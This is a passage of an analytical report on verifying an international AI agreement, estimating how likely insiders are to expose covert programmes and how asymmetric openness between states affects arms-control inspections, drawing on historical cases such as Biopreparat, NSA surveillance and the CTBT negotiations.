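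Belarus harassed campaigners against a nuclear power station and in 2021 closed down Ecohome, one of the groups involved. The convention's other parties voted to suspend Belarus's rights unless it reversed the closure. Belarus left the convention in 2022. The case publicly established that Belarus had broken its promise, but it did not restore Ecohome. Belarus lost little by leaving an environmental treaty. An AI agreement could make withdrawal more damaging by tying the supply of chips to membership.

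The UN Convention against Corruption has about 190 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. Article 33 requires each only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption in good faith to the competent authorities, so a government can comply without adopting any protections. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* reports an estimate that 70 per cent of the parties lack strong enough protection in their national laws. Even full compliance would not help someone who told a foreign inspector about a secret AI project, because the article covers only corruption offences.

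The European Court of Human Rights offers stronger protection because its judgments bind governments. Kagiaros, a legal scholar, says that states under its authority must weigh the harm to national security against the public interest before punishing someone for breaking official secrecy. In 2013 the court ruled for Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence employee who had exposed illegal phone tapping to the press. In 2009 it had ruled against Grigory Pasko, a Russian naval journalist convicted of planning to give secret notes to a Japanese contact. The court might treat an insider who spoke to a foreign verifier more like Pasko than Bucur.

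Kagiaros favours laws that list the kinds of wrongdoing an intelligence employee may disclose. An AI treaty could add violations of its terms to such a list and name the verifier as a lawful recipient, so judges would not have to decide each time whether the disclosure served the public. That would help in a country with independent judges. Russia left the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in 2022, and China was never under it.

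### Relatives and exiles

Exit controls can make a reward ineffective. North Korea sealed its border in January 2020, and the number of defectors reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, even though South Korea still offered them money. Most of these defectors were not insiders with secrets, and China's pandemic travel restrictions also kept many people from reaching South Korea. North Korea has also often made diplomats leave a child at home when they go abroad.

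Relatives remain vulnerable after an insider escapes. In 2017 agents working for China flew the 82-year-old father of a former Chinese official to New Jersey to press his son to return. China had accused the son of corruption, not of revealing secrets, but it could use the same method against a whistleblower. In 2023 Hong Kong's police offered rewards of HK$1 million (about $128,000) each for information leading to the arrest of eight exiled activists. Two years later they charged the father of Anna Kwok, one of the eight, with trying to handle her insurance policy.

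A few governments have also pursued the exiles themselves. Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot, flew his military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023. Ukraine had already helped his family leave Russia, and it promised him $500,000. He moved to Spain and lived under a false name, but gunmen shot him dead there six months after his escape. Spanish investigators suspected Russian involvement, but no court has convicted anyone. Such murders are rare, and Alibek lived openly in the United States for years. But a potential whistleblower is more likely to hear about Kuzminov than about exiles who live safely.

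Host countries can protect an engineer who reports by prosecuting foreign agents and providing guards or a new identity, but they can do much less for her parent in Hangzhou. The verifier could try to get the whole family out before inspecting the site, as the Americans got Alibek's wife and children out before he talked. That would take time, and if the family needed permission to travel, asking for it could draw attention to the engineer before inspectors arrived. Secure visits to the verifier inside China would let her report without leaving the country, but if her government later identified her as the source, it could still reach her and her family.

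## Estimating the chance that an insider exposes a covert programme

Secure channels, rewards and asylum would all work by raising the reporting rate, which is the chance that an insider who knows about the programme gets a disclosure to the verifier in a given year. A simple formula converts this rate into a probability of detection. Nobody has measured the rate for secret AI work, and rough figures for other kinds of secrets differ by more than a factor of 100.

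### The simplest model

Suppose N insiders know about a covert programme, it runs for T years, and each of them has the same small chance r of reporting it in any one year. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − r, so all of them stay silent throughout with probability (1 − r)^(N × T). For small r this is almost exactly e^(−NrT), and the detection probability is

1 − e^(−NrT)

where NrT is the average number of reports the verifier should expect.

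With 500 insiders and five years, a reporting rate of 4 in a million per insider per year gives 0.01 expected reports and a detection probability of about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 2.5 expected reports and a probability of about 92 per cent. The first rate comes from a published estimate, while the second is only an assumption. Insider reporting could therefore be almost useless to a verifier or nearly sufficient on its own, depending on which rate is closer to the truth.

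The AI company Conjecture used similar arithmetic in a policy on its research secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it falls to 4 per cent. These inputs are also illustrative, and they imply that people are far more likely to leak than under the lower rate above.

The formula holds only if insiders decide independently, the rate never changes, and the verifier believes every report and acts on it. None of these assumptions holds in real programmes, and they mostly fail in ways that help the violator.

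### Why the real probability is usually lower

Secrecy rules can reduce N even if the workforce stays the same size. If managers divide the work so that only 25 of the 500 workers understand its purpose, the probability of exposure at the higher rate falls from 92 to 12 per cent.

Loyalty reduces the chance of detection most when the whole team shares it. If half of the 500 would never talk and the other half are twice as likely to talk as before, the expected number of reports is the same, so the probability is still 92 per cent. Suppose instead that the government has an even chance of assembling a team in which nobody would talk, and otherwise gets a team whose members all report at 2 in 1,000. The average rate is still the same, but the detection probability drops to 50 per cent, and adding staff or years could not raise it further. A war, or a general belief that the rival is cheating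 too, could silence a whole team.

If the number of insiders (N) or the yearly chance that each one reports (r) changes over time, the expected number of reports is the sum of N × r for each year. If the staff grows steadily from nobody to 500 over the five years, the higher rate of 1 in 1,000 a year gives a 71 per cent chance of exposure. Former employees who still know the secret, such as Vanunu, raise that chance. But if the programme needs only eight months to gain a decisive lead, even 500 insiders reporting at the same rate would have a 28 per cent chance of exposing it in time.

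A report also has to arrive, persuade somebody and lead to action. Baker and colleagues warn that an inspected state might block or alter whistleblowers' messages, and the *New York Times* held its wiretapping story for more than a year. If only one attempted report in five gets through and leads to an inspection, the probability of detection falls from 92 to 39 per cent. That calculation assumes each report succeeds or fails independently, but a single obstacle, such as an accused state's veto over inspections, can stop every report at once. If the verifier has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the veto, the detection probability is about 18 per cent (20 per cent of 92), and more reports could not raise it above 20 per cent.

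These losses multiply. If 25 people understand the programme and one report in five leads to action, the chance of exposure over five years is only 2.5 per cent, even at the higher rate.

### Grimes's estimate from three scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated that each insider has a 4 in a million chance per year of exposing a secret. He wanted to show that hoaxes involving whole professions, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret. For three American scandals that insiders had exposed, he estimated how many people might have known and how long each scandal lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the lowest rate per person that fit this assumption.

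| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Rate per million per year | Detection probability for 500 people over 5 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 1 |
| FBI forensic science | 500 | 6 | 245 | 46 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, to favour the conspirators. He still calculated that a hoax involving NASA's 411,000 staff would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. But by his figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent risk of exposure, and a covert AI programme might need far fewer people.

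Grimes's head counts are very rough. For PRISM, which collected messages from internet companies, he used the entire NSA staff of 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. He deliberately chose high counts because they lower the estimate. But the resulting rate of 4 in a million is per agency employee, so applying it to 500 people who all know the secret understates the chance of exposure. If 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the rate would be about 120 in a million per insider who knew, and 500 such insiders would have a 26 per cent chance of exposing a programme within five years.

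The dates are debatable too. Grimes started the FBI case in 1992, when the chemist Frederic Whitehurst was starting to send his superiors hundreds of letters about bad forensic work. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would have cut the estimate more than tenfold. The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, was hardly a secret, because its doctors had published results in medical journals for decades.

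A reader found a mathematical mistake within three days of publication. For a one-off secret whose keepers gradually die, the paper showed the chance of exposure rising for 29 years and then falling. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that the curve could never fall, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016) replaced the faulty equations that March in *Correction*. He had written that the risk for a one-off secret passes 5 per cent at about 650 participants, and he changed this to 1,328 participants over ten years. The results for groups of constant size, including the figure of 4 in a million, did not change.

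In the discussion that nmrqip started, another reader objected that three cases could not support a general figure when their rates differed by a factor of more than fifty. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Both have a point, but the uncertainty is larger than the spread between the three rates. Even if Grimes had known every head count exactly, the date of a single exposure would still be compatible with rates that differ by a factor of almost 60.

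All three secrets also came out, which is a more serious problem. If 100 programmes, each with 1,000 insiders, ran for ten years at a true exposure rate of 4 in a million per insider per year, insiders would expose about four of them, after roughly five years on average. A researcher who had heard only of those four and used Grimes's method would calculate a rate of about 150 in a million, nearly 40 times too high.

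Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed conspiracies may bias his estimate upwards. He thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than make up for this, because even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so using it as evidence repeats the same bias. His head counts lower the estimate and his choice of cases raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger, so 4 in a million is not a safe lower limit.

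The American wiretapping programme offers a better head count, because the NSA's inspector general recorded how many people had clearance. If an average of 500 to 3,000 people were cleared over the 4.2 years before the *Times* published, there was one exposure per 2,100 to 12,600 person-years, or 80 to 480 per million person-years. At that rate, 500 insiders would have an 18 to 70 per cent chance of exposing a programme within five years. Nearly a dozen officials talked to the reporters, which might suggest a rate about ten times higher, but some of them probably talked only because the reporters already had the story. The estimate also rests on a single case, which is widely known because it leaked.

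### A rough figure for Biopreparat

The same calculation is possible for a closed state. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian half of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, had about 30,000 staff, and its first known defector left about 16 years after its creation. That is one disclosure in 480,000 person-years, or about 2 per million person-years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the organisation must have had fewer staff in its early years.

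Most of those people did not know the programme's purpose, and nobody has a reliable count of those who did, so the table uses three possible numbers.

| Share of staff who knew the purpose | People who knew | Rate per million knowing insiders per year | Detection probability for 500 knowing insiders over 5 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 21 | 5 |
| 1% | 300 | 208 | 41 |

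The similarity between Biopreparat's 2 in a million and Grimes's 4 in a million does not show that the political system makes no difference, because both figures were calculated by dividing by a whole workforce, not just the people who knew the secret. If between 1 and 10 per cent of Biopreparat's staff knew its purpose, the rate among them was between about 20 and 200 in a million, which overlaps with the range for the American wiretapping programme. Insiders in the open state may have been twenty times as likely to talk as those in Biopreparat, or no more likely.

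The average also obscures the fifteen years without a defector before Vladimir Pasechnik left. By the time he did, the Soviet Union was already losing control of Eastern Europe, so the earlier years are more relevant to a verifier dealing with a stable government. If the rate in those years had been above about 7 in a million per employee, the chance of seeing no defectors would have been less than 5 per cent. The rate was therefore probably lower than that, and it could have been much lower.

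### What silence proves

If nobody reports a violation for five years, the verifier has some reason to think that there is none. But organisations often give this kind of evidence too much weight. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on the risk from insiders, argues that organisations underestimate how many spies they employ because they mistake a lack of evidence of spies for evidence that there are none.

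Bayes' rule gives the right weight. Let q be the verifier's initial probability that the state is cheating, and S the chance that a real programme would have stayed hidden, which in the simple model is e^(−NrT). If an innocent state produces no reports, the probability of cheating after the silence is

qS / (qS + 1 − q)

Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that a covert programme exists at 20 per cent, and assumes it would have 500 insiders. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, five years without a disclosure lower the verifier's estimate to about 2 per cent. If that chance is 4 in a million, the estimate barely changes, falling to 19.8 per cent.

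In practice the verifier does not know which rate applies. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, distinguish between chance events and ignorance of how a system works, and consider ignorance the main difficulty in judging whether states could build nuclear weapons undetected. Ignorance is also the main difficulty in judging whether insiders would report a covert programme. If the verifier thinks the two reporting rates equally likely, five years without a report lower the probability of cheating from 20 to 12 per cent. Another five lower it only to 11 per cent, because a state that had cheated for that long without being reported would almost certainly be one where insiders rarely report. Waiting longer therefore does little to make up for not knowing the rate.

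The verifier also has to guess N, and a government that plans to cheat will keep it small. If only 25 people would know, five years without a report leave the probability at 18 per cent, even at the higher rate. The sensible assumption is the smallest team that could do the work, which may be much smaller than the teams AI companies employ.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes a measure that could make an absence of whistleblower reports more informative. Five or more employees from different divisions of an AI organisation would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way or planned. An employee asked to sign who knew of such research could no longer just keep quiet, but would have to lie or refuse. This would help only with organisations that the verifier knows about, since a secret military team would not be asked to sign.

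### Estimates for AI projects

Recent proposals for AI agreements rely on whistleblowers without estimating how often they would report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives a plausible number of relevant researchers, in the thousands or tens of thousands, but no reporting rate. It also guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but that figure, which the paper calls speculative, is about how many people would obey the ban, not how many would report violations. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden chips, also without a rate.

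*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies automating their research in secret, argues that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and with the magnitude of the development. The formula already includes the number of people. If the second claim is true, people would be most likely to report the most dangerous programmes, but workers on the Manhattan Project mostly kept quiet despite its magnitude.

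MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) comes closer to a prediction. It describes a violator that trains a model across tens of thousands of small hidden sites, each visited by technicians, and concludes that nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. That is true, but it does not show that a report is likely. If 1,000 technicians understood what they were maintaining and the network ran for two years, the chance of at least one report would be 86 per cent if each technician had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting per year, but less than 1 per cent if that chance were 4 in a million.

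Treaty drafters have little power over how brave insiders are, but they can write rules that force a violator to employ more of them. The post also describes a change of this kind to the draft treaty, which would help whatever the reporting rate is. The draft originally used computing speed to decide which groups of chips needed monitoring, and MIRI added a limit on their memory. MIRI calculates that a violator would then need five times as many hidden sites. If the number of technicians who understood the project grew in proportion, so would the expected number of reports.

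Models of other covert programmes have the same gap. Allison and Herzog simulate a race between technologies for hiding nuclear programmes and technologies for finding them. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20 on abstract scales, and say the model is meant to organise thought, not to predict. The 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied cannot fill the gap either, because they include nobody who stayed silent.

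### Data that could separate open and closed states

To measure the rate, researchers would need a list of secret programmes compiled without regard to whether they leaked. For each programme, they would need the number of people who understood it in each year and the date of any first disclosure. They could then divide the number of disclosures by the total person-years, counting every year of the programmes that never leaked. They would have to do this separately for open and closed states, and preferably for stable and collapsing governments too.

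Ten disclosures in each group would be enough to estimate that group's rate to within roughly a factor of two. If the true rate is 100 per million insiders per year, observing ten disclosures would require about 100,000 person-years of data, for example from 20 programmes that each had 500 insiders and lasted ten years. If the rate is 4 per million, it would require 500 such programmes, which is probably more than historians will ever find.

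Open states have some of the records needed for this estimate, such as the NSA's counts of people with clearance. The US Merit Systems Protection Board has also surveyed federal employees about whether they had seen wrongdoing and whether they reported it. Such surveys include people who kept quiet, but they mostly cover ordinary waste and rule-breaking, which are much safer to report than a secret weapon.

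For closed states, the most useful cases are programmes that the government itself revealed. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The archives of fallen regimes are another source, but they may overstate the rate of exposure, since people talk more when a government is collapsing.

The parties to an AI agreement could also collect their own data on how often insiders report violations. Governments could plant harmless errors in the declarations that employees check on their visits to the verifier, and the verifier could count how many visitors pointed them out. This would be a small version of Szilard's game with hidden bombs, and a closed state could distort it in the same way, by letting its staff report the planted errors while scaring them out of reporting real ones. The measured rate in such a state would therefore be closer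 to an upper limit on the true reporting rate than to an estimate of it.

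## How one-sided openness affects arms control bargaining

Even if researchers could measure how often insiders report in each country, governments would still have to decide whether they could accept the difference. American officials faced a similar decision in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that Washington thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the secretive Soviet Union, so it pressed for inspections and Moscow resisted them. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

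1. Some violations, such as banned research on a few chips, are visible mainly to the people who work on them.
2. Insiders in an open state are more likely to report what they see.
3. An open state's cheating is therefore more likely to come to light.
4. So the open state will either refuse the agreement or demand intrusive inspections, which the closed state will reject as spying.

It is plausible, although nobody has measured it, that insiders report violations more often in open states than in closed ones. Even if they do, that would not by itself justify an open state's refusing an agreement. A government that intends to comply loses little if its own cheating would be easy to detect, but it needs a good chance of detecting its rival's. Washington should therefore care mainly about how likely it is to discover a Chinese violation, not about whether Beijing is more likely to discover an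 American one.

The difference in openness has some disadvantages for the more open state. It would find it harder to keep a secret project in reserve in case the agreement collapsed. Journalists would also expose more of its lawful defence work, as they did with the American germ projects, and it would have to answer more accusations. These disadvantages make an agreement less attractive, but a government that seriously feared an AI race would probably accept them.

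### Why inspections can be dangerous to accept

If too few Chinese insiders would report, the obvious remedy is more inspection, which states often refuse. Two rivals could save the cost of an arms race by limiting their weapons and letting each other check, but they rarely do. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can usually see other things too, such as where its defences are weak.

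In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no level of inspection will work, even if both governments would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

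The minimum depends partly on how fast a state could arm. Suppose that in each period it can pay a cost k for a chance λ of completing a weapon, and that the rival notices an attempt with probability τ. Ignoring the discount on future rewards, the state will comply if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k

Here S is the most the rival can offer in return for compliance, and W is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the rival caught it. With S = 10, W = 50 and k = 1, a state with a 10 per cent chance of success per period will comply if the rival has at least a 33 per cent chance of noticing. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the rival needs about an 88 per cent chance of noticing. A fast-moving technology like AI may therefore need much better monitoring than battleships, which took years to build.

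The most inspection a state would accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman imagine a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites and inspectors would learn few secrets. In a state that controls its press and puts the military in charge of the sites, inspectors might discover corruption, economic trouble or disloyal officers. Verifying a closed state's compliance takes more inspectors because fewer of its insiders talk, but the state also has more to lose by admitting them.

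Iraq had this problem in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the weapons without learning about his bodyguards. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the 2003 war if inspections hadn't endangered Saddam. That seems too confident, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and many American officials wanted Saddam removed regardless of the weapons.

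### When secrecy is a military asset

In July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, that monitoring before disarmament was "nothing other than intelligence", according to the Soviet record of their meeting (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, 1961). He worried that the Americans would find fewer weapons than they expected and lose interest in disarming. Once both countries had disarmed, he said, inspectors could go anywhere, provided that Soviet inspectors could do the same in America.

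Khrushchev had good reason to worry that openness would expose Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, while many Americans believed it was ahead in the missile race. American satellites soon revealed how few it had, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly declared that the United States was stronger, which undercut Khrushchev's threats over Berlin. A state that is weaker than its rivals believe can use secrecy to partly make up for the weapons it lacks.

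China, which has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, has a similar reason for secrecy. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies is the most useful kind. Under an AI agreement, a government that was behind might not want inspectors to discover how few working chips it had, and one that feared sabotage would not want to give its rival a list of its data centres.

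A state can also become less willing to admit inspectors after signing a treaty. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help.

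Open states hide weaknesses too. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. On germ weapons, China now says it supports a binding treaty protocol with inspections, while the United States rejected one in 2001. China risks little by supporting such a protocol as long as American opposition makes it unlikely, but its position is still the opposite of what one would expect from the asymmetry argument.

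### How rivals have got around the problem

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of such large ships. Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's missile silos, which made their first limits on long-range missiles possible in 1972.

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to verify because they were carried on trucks that could move at night. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, and Moscow refused. The demand was not entirely serious, since American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting Moscow to refuse. Once an agreement looked possible, they realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories.

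The Americans then proposed watching the exit of a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how a permitted one worked. Some cheating might have escaped it, but both sides thought the risk acceptable and signed a treaty in 1987. By then the Soviet leadership had concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a country can make such agreements possible. Both governments also wanted a treaty. Better verification cannot help until governments want an agreement, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

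Confidential Computing might do for AI what the sensor did for missiles, by letting a verifier test a model without copying it. The United States or China might be able to break current versions, so *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests running the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Such checks could make inspections of declared computing much safer to accept, but they would not find an undeclared site or a few researchers sharing a server.

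### How much detection is enough

To deter a closed state from cheating, the chance of catching it only has to be high enough to give cheating a negative expected payoff, even if an open state would be more likely to be caught. The threshold is again G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the loss from exposure.

Human and technical detection both count towards this threshold. If insiders would expose a covert programme with probability s, technical detection (by inspectors and instruments) has to work independently with a probability above

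1 − (L/(G + L)) / (1 − s)

The table shows the result for a modest and a strong temptation to cheat. The values of s are only illustrations.

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Threshold | Technical detection needed if s = 0 | If s = 0.2 | If s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.125 | None |
| 7 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.4 |

Suppose s is 0.2 in the closed state and 0.5 in the open one. With the modest temptation, a technical detection probability of just over 0.125 in the closed state is enough to make the agreement work, even though the open state's insiders are two and a half times as likely to expose a violation. With the strong temptation, the required probability in the closed state is 0.625. The difference between the two countries is the same in both cases, so the second agreement is much harder to verify because the temptation to cheat is stronger. Even if nobody in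 the closed state reported violations, the requirement would rise only from 0.625 to 0.7.

Whether instruments can reach a 62.5 per cent chance of detection depends on the violation. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip records, network taps and power sensors largely independent. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have about a 66 per cent chance, just enough for the harder case.

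But these tools monitor known data centres. Technical methods could have almost no chance of detecting banned research on a single server. If insiders then had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the work, they would deter it only if the loss from exposure were more than four times the gain from cheating. The asymmetry argument is most convincing here, because an open state could reasonably refuse a ban that it could hardly check in its rival's laboratories.

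A verifier could also try to increase L, the loss a cheating government suffers if exposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If a cheating government expects this, L may be small. In the example with a gain of 3, cutting L from 7 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.75, and the technical detection needed in the closed state from 0.125 to about 0.69.

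The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty but did not withdraw until 2019. An AI agreement could set penalties in advance, such as an immediate halt to chip sales, so that a cheating state could not count on a similar delay.

### Would Beijing trust an American leak?

Openness may also be an advantage in negotiations. The political scientist Charles Lipson argues that democracies make more reliable treaty partners, partly because outsiders can see what they are doing. Coe and Vaynman expect two open states to reach agreements more easily than two closed ones, but do not test this. If American insiders and journalists would expose half of all U.S. violations, China could rely less on its inspectors, and the United States could make a believable promise while revealing fewer other secrets.

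This works only if Beijing believes that violations would leak. It might suspect that American editors would hold back a story at the government's request, as the *New York Times* did for more than a year. It might also suspect that Washington had staged a leak. That suspicion would have some basis, since the FBI once used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports about American germ weapons. But a government has little reason to fake evidence of its own cheating. Beijing would have more reason to doubt a leaked report that a secret project had ended, or to doubt that a lack of leaks meant there were no violations.

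During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States insisted that a country should be able to use its own intelligence when requesting an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), some definitions of such intelligence included whistleblowers, leaks and spies. Pakistan's foreign minister objected that such intelligence could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that few countries had the means to gather it, so relying on it would put most parties in an "extremely unequal position".

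The final CTBT text allowed the use of national intelligence if a country had obtained it consistently with international law, which Russian negotiators took to exclude espionage. China accepted this and then won a stricter voting rule, under which an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The United States had originally wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority objected. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from Stanford University's CISAC, names possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm near the end of the talks.

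China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 with a declaration opposing the use of "espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Iran declared that national technical means should not include information from either source.

Unequal access to intelligence did not stop China and the United States from signing. But neither has ratified the treaty and it has never entered into force, so nobody knows whether the compromise would hold if one country accused another of a violation. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would face China's objection more directly. China would have to accept text saying that a report to the verifier is a lawful part of verification, not espionage.

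### Extra inspections for one side

Inspectors could make up for the missing insider reports in a closed state by visiting it more often. If the gain is 7, the loss is 3, and each visit has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the open state would need 10 visits and the closed state 20.

China would probably object to a treaty that openly prescribed these numbers. Its white paper opposes double standards and calls for nondiscriminatory arms control, and Khrushchev also insisted on equal rights to inspect. Germany accepted much harsher supervision than its neighbours after the First World War only because it had lost.

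Both states could accept 20 visits instead. The chance of exposing a violation in the open state would then be 82 per cent, more than the agreement requires, so its government would have to show foreigners more than necessary. The closed state might still think the visits were unequal. CIA analysts studying mutual inspections in 1951 expected the United States to learn more about general conditions than the Soviet Union would, because so much about America was already public.

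A more promising approach is to apply the same rule to everyone and accept unequal results. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other country, and it also had the most declared industrial facilities. The white paper presents the number of inspections as evidence of good conduct rather than as an insult.

An AI agreement could likewise base the number of visits on how many chips a state declares and how much of its computing the verifier can check from public records, such as those on purchases and electricity use. A closed state would receive more visits at first but could reduce the number by publishing more. Beijing might still object that the rule would require little of Washington, because American companies already disclose much of this information.
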